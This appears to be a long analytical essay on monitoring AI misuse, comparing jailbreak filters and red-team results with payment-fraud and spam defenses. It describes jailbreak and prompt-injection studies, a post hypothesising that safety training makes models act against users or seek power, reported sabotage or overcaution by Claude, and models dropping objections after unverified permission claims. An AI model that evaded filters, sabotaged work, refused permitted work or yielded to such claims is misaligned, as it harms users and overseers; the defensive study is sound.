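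The right value of λ depends on the ratio of users to attackers and on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a loose filter has Q = 90% and R = 99%, while a strict one has Q = 98% and R = 95%. With 10,000 user sessions for each attacker session, the strict filter prevents 0.08 more successful attacks per attacker session and blocks 400 more user sessions. It's better only if a successful attack does more harm than blocking 5,000 user sessions, which means λ is below two thirds.

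To get realistic attacks, Pfister and colleagues built Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password, and collected 279,000 attacks. The game records whether each attack worked, so the researchers don't have to guess from how malicious it looks. They also treat the distribution of attacks as depending on the defense. However, an operator would have to adjust for the fact that players risked nothing by failing and that the basic score gives every successful attack the same weight, however serious it is.

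Pfister and colleagues found that a defense inside the model, such as added instructions to guard a secret, can make the model's answers less useful even if it never refuses. Counting refusals misses this loss, so they suggest also checking whether answers have become shorter. They recommend narrowing what the application can do, combining several defenses, and using adaptive defenses that take earlier messages into account.

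An adaptive defense can stop many attacks while disrupting few legitimate users. Suppose the filter above ends a session after three blocked messages. An attacker's chance of success falls from 64% to 14%, while only about 1 in 7,500 users who send 20 harmless messages would lose a session. But false positives tend to hit the same people repeatedly. A Rust programmer who often types "unsafe" could reach three blocks in a morning. An attacker can also start another session unless the operator can link it to the first.

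### Could safeguards make a model misbehave?

Training a model to resist misuse can make it less helpful, and some critics think it can do worse harm. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, a LessWrong forum post, simeon_c (2026) argues that this training can turn a model against its own users. The post responds to an incident in which, by simeon_c's account, an AI system in effect told the author's cofounder "I'm afraid I can't do that".

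A model that must refuse some requests whatever anyone says has to resist persistent, skilled manipulation better than any human could. simeon_c believes this makes models "paranoid" about anything close to the forbidden subjects, and that when they encounter it, they might act against a legitimate user or try to gain power.

This is a hypothesis, and a single incident can't establish the cause. simeon_c notes that many recent incidents have involved cybersecurity, but that could be because developers test models heavily on cybersecurity tasks, which often give the model tools it can misuse. A model might also have refused out of ordinary overcaution.

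simeon_c proposes three tests:

- Outside researchers could give a model prompts that range from close to cybersecurity to completely unrelated, and measure how often it misbehaves. simeon_c predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject.
- OpenAI and Anthropic could each estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models, then double it to allow for the other company. If the result is above 50%, simeon_c would remove the cybersecurity safeguards trained into the models.
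- Developers could compare models that have more or less safety training, each with content filters ranging from none to very strict.

Comparing models would be the most informative, because researchers could keep the task the same and change only the safeguards. If they varied only the prompts, they could confuse the effect of safety training with the effect of the prompts' subject. The share of attacks that used the companies' models would be a poor measure of the safeguards' value, because it leaves out the attacks they prevented. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten attempts to use these models for attacks, the remaining tenth could still make up more than half of all attacks.

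simeon_c's own best guess is that developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters, and help defenders adopt AI faster. For biological risks, the post favors keeping the separate classifiers and removing the safeguards trained into the model. But simeon_c also suspects that filters alone could cause trouble, because a filter that shuts down an agent's run gives the agent a reason to avoid triggering it. The post calls this a weakly held belief and asks for experiments before any large change. It had drawn no comments on LessWrong.

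A similar dispute about machine learning research began a few days later. In *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, Pearl (2026) reports that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to sabotage such work "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but that it had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2. Anthropic attributes the behavior to overcaution. Missing skills, overcaution and sabotage could all produce the same bad code, so users' complaints aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

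### Who pays for each mistake

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the harm that a looser monitor would let through. In the first example, a monitor with a 0.38% false positive rate raises about 400 false alarms for every harmful exchange it catches. If it blocks automatically, it's worth using only if preventing one harmful exchange matters more than avoiding about 400 needless blocks. That probably isn't true for rude messages, but it clearly is for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic justified its broad biology filter by citing the possibility of catastrophe.

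If nine out of ten blocked attackers get the help they want by rewording the request or going elsewhere, there are 4,000 needless blocks for each attacker actually stopped, instead of 400. Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same attack code, which suggests that blocking Fable 5 from writing it prevented little harm. But in biology, the company's assessments found that Fable 5 could give malicious actors significant help they couldn't find elsewhere.

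False positives mostly burden people other than those the monitor protects. Users lose time and get less use from the model when a filter blocks them, and the operator pays for reviewers and research. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. Business customers also gave up some privacy, because the company now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

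Harm that oversight misses often falls on people who never used the system. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack by about 700 AI agents in a test run by OpenAI, according to an investigation summarized in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). An operator that listens only to its customers will hear a lot about false positives and little from such victims, which gives it a reason to loosen its filters. Government action can lead an operator to tighten them instead. After the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false positives in routine coding to block a technique that Anthropic said had exposed no unique capability.

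## What do payment fraud and spam show about opponents who adapt?

For decades, banks and email providers have faced opponents who adapt. They mostly relied on noticing new attacks quickly and updating their filters, and rarely had guarantees that hold against any sequence of attacks. Customers' habits and email topics also kept changing for innocent reasons. Their record therefore helps us judge how well an operator can do by reacting to an adversary instead of preparing for the worst one.

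### Two kinds of change in card payments

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described a working fraud-detection system, based on the one their industrial partner used. A payment request first has to pass basic checks, such as whether the PIN is right and the account has enough money. Simple rules then block requests that look clearly fraudulent. These rules have to be quick, and they have to raise very few false alarms because each one stops a genuine purchase.

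The remaining payments go through, and the system then compares each one with the cardholder's past purchases, using handwritten rules and a trained model. A rule might give a high score to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards, and if a holder confirms fraud, the bank blocks the card.

Card transaction data change because cardholders' shopping habits shift, as they do during the holidays, and because fraudsters invent new methods. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call both changes drift and retrain their model daily to keep up. They don't measure how much each contributes. The distinction matters little for daily retraining as long as tomorrow's frauds resemble recent ones.

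Missing and wrong labels are a bigger problem. One of their datasets has 54 million online payments from ten months, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. That is roughly 180,000 payments a day, including 360 frauds, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The other payments have no label until a cardholder disputes them or enough time passes, perhaps a month, for the bank to assume they were genuine. A fraud that nobody notices is therefore labeled as genuine in the training data.

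The investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only payments that the model already found suspicious. The late labels cover everything, but they are out of date and so numerous that they swamp the recent ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate model on each kind and averaged their fraud probabilities. In both of their datasets, this gave more accurate alerts than training one model on all the labels together. They also created sudden changes by joining months that weren't consecutive. After the change, the share of checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with a model that used only late labels.

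Checking some payments at random would give the model a more representative sample, and it is also the strategy recommended in the theory of inspection games. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic because each random check would leave a riskier payment unchecked, and investigators would ignore the request. A bank can manage without random checks because many cardholders eventually report the frauds that investigators missed, but a monitor that gets no such reports needs random checks much more.

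### When one route closes

Chip cards are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic strip. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Union's banking regulator and central bank (EBA and ECB, 2025), the worldwide standard for chip cards helped limit fraud with counterfeit cards. But a chip gives little protection when a thief types a stolen card number into a website.

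Most card fraud now happens without the physical card. In 2024, remote payments made up 28% of the value of card payments in the European Economic Area but 83% of the value of card fraud. The fraud rate was 0.091% of the money spent remotely, 13 times the 0.007% rate for money spent in person. Theft of card details accounted for more than half of the remote losses.

This is the pattern you'd expect if chips had pushed fraudsters online, but it doesn't show how many moved. The figures start in 2022, long after European banks introduced chip cards. Remote fraud might also be more common because using a stolen number is easier than stealing a card. Even a before-and-after comparison would have to allow for the growth of online shopping, which would have attracted fraudsters anyway.

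More recent evidence suggests that fraud concentrates where protection is weak. EU rules require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, so payers must prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Card payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where the rules may not apply, had a fraud rate about 17 times that of domestic payments. Foreign purchases may be riskier for other reasons too, so authentication probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

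Fraudsters can also get around authentication by persuading the account holder, who can pass every check, to make the payment. In the EEA, such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The regulator's press release, EBA (2025), concludes that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers will require new measures.

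British figures show a similar shift. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that losses from payments the customer hadn't authorized fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while losses from transfers that victims were persuaded to make rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Among these transfers, losses from fake invoices and from impersonating company bosses fell to record lows, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs.

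But in 2024 the trend went the other way, according to MoneyAge's *Over £1.1bn stolen through fraud in 2024*. Losses from transfers that victims were persuaded to make fell by 2%, while the number of remote card purchases made with stolen details rose by 22%. Fraudsters seem to move between methods as opportunities change. One year's figures can therefore be misleading, because a method that declines can return the next year.

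Unauthorized fraud cases in Britain rose by 11% in 2025, but the losses from them fell. The consumer group Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to avoid the banks' defenses. That would be a rational response to monitoring that checks large payments more closely, but it is only one possible explanation.

### The size of the problem

Payment fraud in the EEA came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, but was only about 0.002% of the money paid. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that about 1 in 10,000 payments was fraudulent. The number of frauds in Ireland barely rose in 2025, so almost all of the 27% increase in the total lost came from larger losses per fraud.

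UK Finance says that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. These figures leave out the genuine payments that banks declined by mistake, so they don't show the full cost of preventing fraud or whether the filters were too strict.

Even a low error rate could block many genuine payments. People made about 111 billion payments with EEA cards in 2024, of which 17 million, or about 1 in 6,500, were fraudulent. If banks wrongly declined 1 in 1,000 genuine payments, an illustrative rate, they would decline about 111 million a year, more than six for every fraud that got through. Most of those customers could try again or use another card, so false positives are easier to tolerate here than in a service where a refusal is final.

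### A game between spammer and filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled the spammer's reaction directly, treating spam filtering as a game in which each side tries to maximize its own payoff. The filter used naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each word as if words appeared independently. The spammer can change spam but not other people's genuine messages. Each change lowers the spammer's payoff, so the spammer looks for the changes that get the message through with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of a delivered message.

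The filter's best decision also depends on the penalty for each kind of error. In one version, the filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for delivering spam and loses 10 for blocking a genuine message. If a message is spam with probability s and genuine with probability g, blocking it scores s − 10g on average and delivering it scores g − s. Blocking is therefore better only if s is more than 5.5 times g.

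In an invented example with those payoffs, messages that mention a free prize appear in the filter's training data as spam 500 times and as genuine mail 10 times. The ratio is 50 to 1, so the filter blocks them. When such messages also contain the word "linguistics", the ratio is only 5 to 1, and the filter delivers them.

The spammer gains 20 points for each delivered message and loses 1 for each added word. Adding "linguistics" is enough to get a message through. The spammer would need four blander words that each only halve the ratio, because three would leave it at 6.25 to 1. The spammer therefore adds "linguistics" to all 500 messages.

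The filter can respond by predicting what a spammer would do. For each message it would normally deliver, it identifies the blocked spam that could most easily have been turned into that message, and counts this spam when estimating how likely the message is to be spam.

| Message | Before the attack | Original decision | After the attack | Adjusted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prize | 500 spam, 10 genuine | Block | 0 spam, 10 genuine | Deliver |
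| Free prize, plus "linguistics" | 5 spam, 1 genuine | Deliver | 505 spam, 1 genuine | Block |

The adjusted filter catches all the spam and blocks one genuine message instead of ten. The attack has made filtering easier, because a message that still looks like ordinary spam probably didn't come from a spammer who knows about the filter.

Dalvi and colleagues found something similar in experiments with 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the payoffs above, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 genuine ones. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam messages, while the adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no genuine messages. The adjusted filter did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, but it still cut misses from 408 to 164.

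Dalvi and colleagues also tested the filters on ordinary drift by training them on the linguistics list and using them on a different collection, in which the genuine messages were about conferences and jobs. The filters did only slightly worse than when they were trained on the new collection itself, whereas a few well-chosen words could defeat them. The researchers therefore argue that learning methods designed for drift aren't sufficient, since they don't allow for changes that depend on the filter.

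The adjusted filter had a big advantage because it was given the spammer's costs and built on the correct assumption that the spammer was attacking the original filter. In a longer game, both sides kept adapting and never reached a stable strategy. Once spammers had used a harmless-looking word often enough, the filter treated it as a sign of spam. Spammers then dropped the word until the filter treated it as harmless again, and went back to using it. The filter's performance alternated between two levels but was always better than an ordinary filter's.

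The spammer was also assumed to know a lot, including exactly how the filter weighed each word. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could get the information. They found efficient ways to reverse engineer filters that add up a weight for each feature, as naive Bayes does, and showed that these worked on real spam data. Keeping a filter's design secret gives limited protection if the attacker can test messages on it.

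### Changing topics and changing disguises

Real spam changed in both ways at once. In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), Fawcett criticized researchers for treating spam filtering as sorting a fixed collection of texts. In one person's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. Advertisements for pornography and mortgages never stopped, while other topics came in bursts. In April 2003, for example, spammers flooded inboxes with advertisements for playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon ended, and most of the words that had identified it stopped being useful to filters.

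Fawcett described the arms race between spammers and filters as a separate cause of change. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which were easy to block. When filters began to check for words like "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put invisible formatting code in the middle of words. Some filters then removed the extra characters before checking the message and counted them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with common English words, much as in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

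Retraining on recent mail works well against new topics because the new words appear in the training data. It works less well against disguises, since a spammer can break up the same word in hundreds of ways. Somebody has to notice the trick and give the filter a new way to measure it, such as counting punctuation inside words. Fawcett expected work on filters to shift toward finding such measurements and hoped researchers could automate the search.

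Fawcett also considered false positives far worse than missed spam, since missed spam is only a slight irritation and a lost genuine message may be important. If people have to search their spam folder for lost mail, the filter no longer saves them much time. Spam filters could therefore let a lot of spam through and still be useful, which made the adversary easier to tolerate.

### Making an attack cost more

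Facebook built its defenses around the opponent's reactions. In 2011, three of its engineers, Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described a system that made 25 billion checks a day on what users read and wrote. They divided each contest with an attacker into four phases:

- **Attack:** the attacker operates without being noticed.
- **Detect:** Facebook has noticed the attack and is preparing a response.
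- **Defense:** the response works, and the attacker hasn't yet realized it.
- **Mutate:** the attacker realizes it and looks for a way around the response.

Facebook wanted the first two phases to be short and the last two long. An attack that earns money for an hour and then takes a week to redesign may not be worth repeating.

Facebook's engineers tried to slow attackers' redesigns by choosing features that were hard for attackers to change as well as informative. In one case, attackers used hijacked accounts to send links to fake login pages, with predictable subject lines. When Facebook blocked these messages, the attackers added punctuation and images, which took almost no effort. Facebook then began to use the messages' IP addresses and users' spam reports, so the attackers needed networks of hijacked computers to disguise their location. A designer who considered only drift would have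 had no reason to prefer an IP address over an equally informative phrase.

Facebook sometimes hid a suspected attacker's messages from everyone else but showed them to the sender as if they had arrived, so that attackers wouldn't notice the defense. An innocent user wouldn't know that anything was wrong, which is also a drawback of Anthropic's hidden restrictions on Fable 5.

Stein and colleagues often preferred a quick response to an accurate one. They considered a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, that is 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. In one attack they describe, every user who entered a password on a fake page gave the attackers another account to send messages from, so the attack grew rapidly. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour, and the volume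 fell as the company returned the accounts to their owners.

Facebook could also measure its system's mistakes by deliberately leaving a small group of users unprotected by a new rule and watching what happened, for example whether they rejected the friend requests that the rule would have blocked. This supplies the labels that are missing when a monitor blocks every suspicious request. The method is acceptable for friend requests because an unwanted one does little harm, but nobody could justify letting through a sample of suspected requests for help with a biological weapon.

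Chain letters needed simpler treatment, even though they could change the data as suddenly as an attack, reaching 1% to 5% of all communication on the site within minutes. Matching messages to similar text generally worked, because the people passing them on weren't trying to hide anything or adapt the messages to the filter.

The engineers were describing their own system, so their paper is better evidence of how Facebook worked than of how well the defense performed.

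### What real attackers do

Much research on adversarial machine learning assumes a stronger opponent than these, one who uses the model's gradients to calculate the most effective disguise. Gradients show how the output would change with a small change to each part of the input. Calculating them directly requires access to the inside of the model, though an attacker can sometimes use a similar model instead.

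Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities compared this research with practice in a 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. The 2023 paper, which is about programs that look for break-ins in network traffic, argues that such attacks are especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. An attack computed against last month's model may fail against this month's.

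*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model, and that resource-intensive defenses against gradient-based attacks are not worthwhile. It points out that outsiders can't see inside a company's detector, which isn't designed to answer their queries. The properties of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

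The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because investigators would have trouble recognizing a successful attack of this kind even if they found one. Simple methods can also do as much damage as sophisticated ones. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment defeated the filter completely by adding the most innocent-looking words first, without computing any gradients. An operator can reasonably conclude that most attackers use simple methods, but that doesn't mean a monitor only needs to withstand mild attacks.

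Some of these reasons also don't apply to chatbots. Anyone can send a public chatbot thousands of messages to see which ones it refuses, or download an open-weight model and compute its gradients.

### Tests that ignore time

A monitor can appear to cope with change because its test included none. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined programs that detect malicious Android apps. Some of these detectors had published F1 scores as high as 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of malicious apps that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

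Pendlebury and colleagues argue that two mistakes in testing commonly inflate such results. The first is splitting several years of apps at random into training and test sets, which lets the detector learn from some apps that are newer than the ones in its test. It may already have seen a later version of a malicious program it is tested on, which no detector in real use could have done.

The other mistake is to test on an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless apps, which hides the effect of a low base rate. A detector that catches 95% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.97 if half of the test apps are malicious, but only 0.65 if 1 in 100 is.

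The remedy is to train only on apps older than every app in the test, use a realistic mix, and track the results over time. Pendlebury and colleagues did this for three detectors, using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. Their method also lets researchers compare ways of slowing the decline, such as having experts label the most informative new apps. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that detectors may still perform inconsistently over time, even with retraining.

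A developer testing a jailbreak filter could make the same mistakes by mixing old and new jailbreaks or by making half of the test prompts harmful. Putting the data in date order would give a more accurate score, though replaying old attacks would still underestimate an adaptive adversary.

### Why reacting quickly was enough

Fast retraining limits the harm from an attack by reducing how often it succeeds before the defense catches up, since total harm is roughly the harm from each success times the number of successes. Suppose a fraudster makes 100 card payments an hour at €76 each, the average value of a fraudulent card payment in the EEA. The loss is about €61,000 if the bank responds after eight hours, but €7,600 if it responds after one.

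This works for cards and spam because each successful attack does little harm, and attackers need many of them to earn much. Each one also gives the defender another example to learn from. Cardholders and email users have a reason to report what the monitor missed, and their reports usually arrive within days or weeks. Afterwards the bank can refund a payment and replace a card, and Facebook can return an account to its owner.

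Fraudulent bank transfers lack some of these advantages. They averaged €2,155 in the EEA in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of the losses, compared with 38% for cards. Their total value rose by 24% that year, while card fraud rose by 4%. This suggests that success with cards may not carry over even to another kind of payment. But transfers differ from card payments in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that smaller and more reversible losses make a monitor more successful.

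Reacting quickly was also enough only in a limited sense, because it didn't stop fraud or spam. Across all payment types in the EEA, the share of money lost to fraud stayed roughly stable from 2022 to 2024, and banks and customers could bear the cost.

### Where AI oversight is different

Some misuse of AI looks much like spam. An attacker who opens thousands of accounts, or plants the same hidden instruction on many web pages, needs volume and leaves plenty of examples. Quick detection and retraining should work reasonably well against such an attacker, as should Facebook's approach of watching for things that are hard for attackers to change.

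The approach is much weaker when one success is enough to do serious harm. In the card example, cutting the response time from eight hours to one saves most of the money, but even the faster response would come too late if the first success gave somebody usable instructions for a weapon.

AI monitors also get worse feedback than fraud detectors. The victim of card fraud sees a strange payment and complains, while a user who gets forbidden help from a chatbot has good reason not to report it. If the chatbot's operator treats a lack of complaints as evidence that nothing went wrong, as banks do after about a month, it will train the monitor to classify missed misuse as harmless.

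Making attacks unprofitable deters only people who attack for profit. A fraudster who takes €76 at a time would lose money by spending a month on each disguise. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer from an AI for political reasons might spend that month, and their failed attempts may be the operator's only chance to notice them.

The comparison is weakest when the possible adversary is the AI system itself. Many people commit card fraud, with different methods and mistakes, so catching some of them teaches a bank something about the rest. Copies of one AI model could all fail in the same way at the same time. If the model misbehaved only where nobody was likely to notice, the operator would have no stream of reported failures to retrain on.

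## What does the record of jailbreaks and safeguards show?

A chatbot's filter has to work against determined attackers from the first day if a single jailbreak could help someone make a chemical weapon. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one of the best-documented attempts to build such a filter. The company published the first generation in February 2025 and the second in January 2026, with figures on how often people broke them.

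### The first generation

The filters are named after a "constitution", a list of principles for which content to allow and which to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had its model Claude write many questions and answers of both kinds, varied their language and style, and used them to train two classifiers. One checked the user's messages and the other checked the model's replies.

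Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports three tests with very different results. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

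Anthropic then built a lighter version of the filters and tested it on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. It reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%.

Finally, Anthropic put a filtered model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. It counted 339 serious participants, who spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another to be borderline.

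The 4.4% score on a fixed set of prompts couldn't have predicted how long the filters would last against people who kept trying. But the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. Normally, it would have updated them and investigated users who kept setting them off.

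### Reading the answer with the question

In the first generation, the classifier that checked answers never saw the questions, so it could not tell whether "Twice a day, after meals" was advice about brushing teeth or taking a drug. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the classifier that checked questions with an "exchange classifier", which checks the question first and then keeps checking the answer alongside it as the model writes. They found that it could work without a separate classifier for answers. Serious failures became rarer, but the filter needed 50% more computing.

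To reduce the computing required, they added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm from the smaller classifier uses some extra computing but doesn't block anybody, so the operator can set a low threshold for flagging.

The first stage of the final version is a "linear probe". For every piece of text a language model reads or writes, it calculates many internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Because the model already calculates these numbers, the probe adds very little computation. It smooths its score over neighboring pieces of text so that one odd word doesn't set it off.

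In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges the probe had passed on.

The two stages seem to make fairly different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched those of a separate classifier less closely than the scores of two such classifiers matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more of these attacks than either did alone.

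### Four versions compared

Anthropic paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious failure if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
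|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the filters need less computing. Anthropic reported in 2025 that they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. If that figure is about right for the first generation in the table, the final version adds less than 1%.

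The fall in refusals is less impressive than the headline figures of 0.38% and 0.05% suggest. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their copy of the first generation on real traffic, it refused only 0.073% of it. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two before it.

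The failure counts are too small to rank the newer versions. If the final version were no better than the one before it, people would still have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. The evidence that the newer versions improved on the first generation is stronger. Together they failed 8 times in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first generation's rate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns.

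The time attackers needed follows a similar pattern. Four of the 13 attacks on the first generation got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Red-teamers found one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. They found none on the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and its one serious failure took 30 hours to find.

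Participants in the bounty program also found no attack that got the two-stage version without a probe to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether a bounty program finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part.

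Cunningham and colleagues found that accidental bugs in the surrounding software could also work as jailbreaks, even if the classifiers themselves were sound. An operator worried about adversaries therefore also has to prevent random faults.

Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered graduate-level science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

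### What a fixed test misses

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains by learning from a defender's responses. In each of their 21 scenarios, an AI model has a job, such as answering support tickets, and a rule that software can check, such as never revealing a certain code. Another AI model attacks it up to 15 times and sees every response, but the defender has no memory of earlier attacks.

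Three models played both attacker and defender in 945 contests. On the first attempt, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain and colleagues gave an earlier range of 8.3% to 19.0% in an abstract for the machine learning conference ICML.

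Some of this increase could come from repetition alone. An attack with a 1% chance of success has about a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent tries. To separate the effect of repetition from that of learning, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers a record of their earlier attempts and withheld it from others. With 15 attempts each, attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none. In the three scenarios used for this comparison, learning from the responses mattered more than the number of tries.

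When Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests, the messages worked again 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against the other two models. This is one reason why replaying old attacks underestimates an attacker who adapts.

An attacker could also target weak points that the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up, Opus gave away a secret in 30 of 60 contests in one scenario, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. For an attacker who wants that secret from Opus, the relevant rate is 50% rather than the 7.9% average. In another scenario, Gemini accepted a false claim of authority in 26 of 60 contests, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Opus never did.

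Letting the defender remember earlier rounds of the same session reduced the attackers' success from 57% to 31% in three scenarios.

These figures don't set an upper limit on what attackers can do, because success was still rising at the 15th attempt and AI attackers sometimes refuse to try things that a person would. The samples are also small, with only five contests for most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

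Fixed tests are still good at exposing weak safeguards. The research group FAR.AI ran about 1,500 prepared attacks on four leading models and estimated what it would cost to break each one reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI deliberately made the test easier than it could have been by leaving out attacks that adapt to refusals, according to Adam Gleave of FAR.AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* A model that passes may therefore only be secure against attackers who don't adapt.

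### How long an expert needs

Nobody has shown that a filter can stop every attack, so the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how much expert time an attack takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. An expert took 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known method. Doing the same to a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

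The improvement was very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some companies had barely improved. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and the institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

The Decoder reports that in a more recent test of cyber misuse, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The two tests covered different models and different kinds of misuse, so the drop from seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards got worse.

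Six or seven hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user but about one working day for an expert. The expert only has to do the work once. If they publish the method, other people can use it with much less effort until the developer blocks it.

### What criminals did

Professional red-teamers show what skilled people can do when paid to try. There is less evidence about what criminals do. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs and other files from people who had used AI for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. It found no sophisticated methods for getting around safeguards. Users mostly just said they had permission, and the models usually complied.

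In one case, a model correctly flagged a bulk-email operator's plan as close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The man then made a single claim about where the addresses had come from. The model couldn't check it, but dropped its objection and added a justification of its own.

Models refused or objected in some cases. One refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization. Another wrote a basic version of a tool for flooding websites with traffic, then objected repeatedly to helping further. When a model refused to look for weaknesses in one company's app, the user switched to a model without safeguards.

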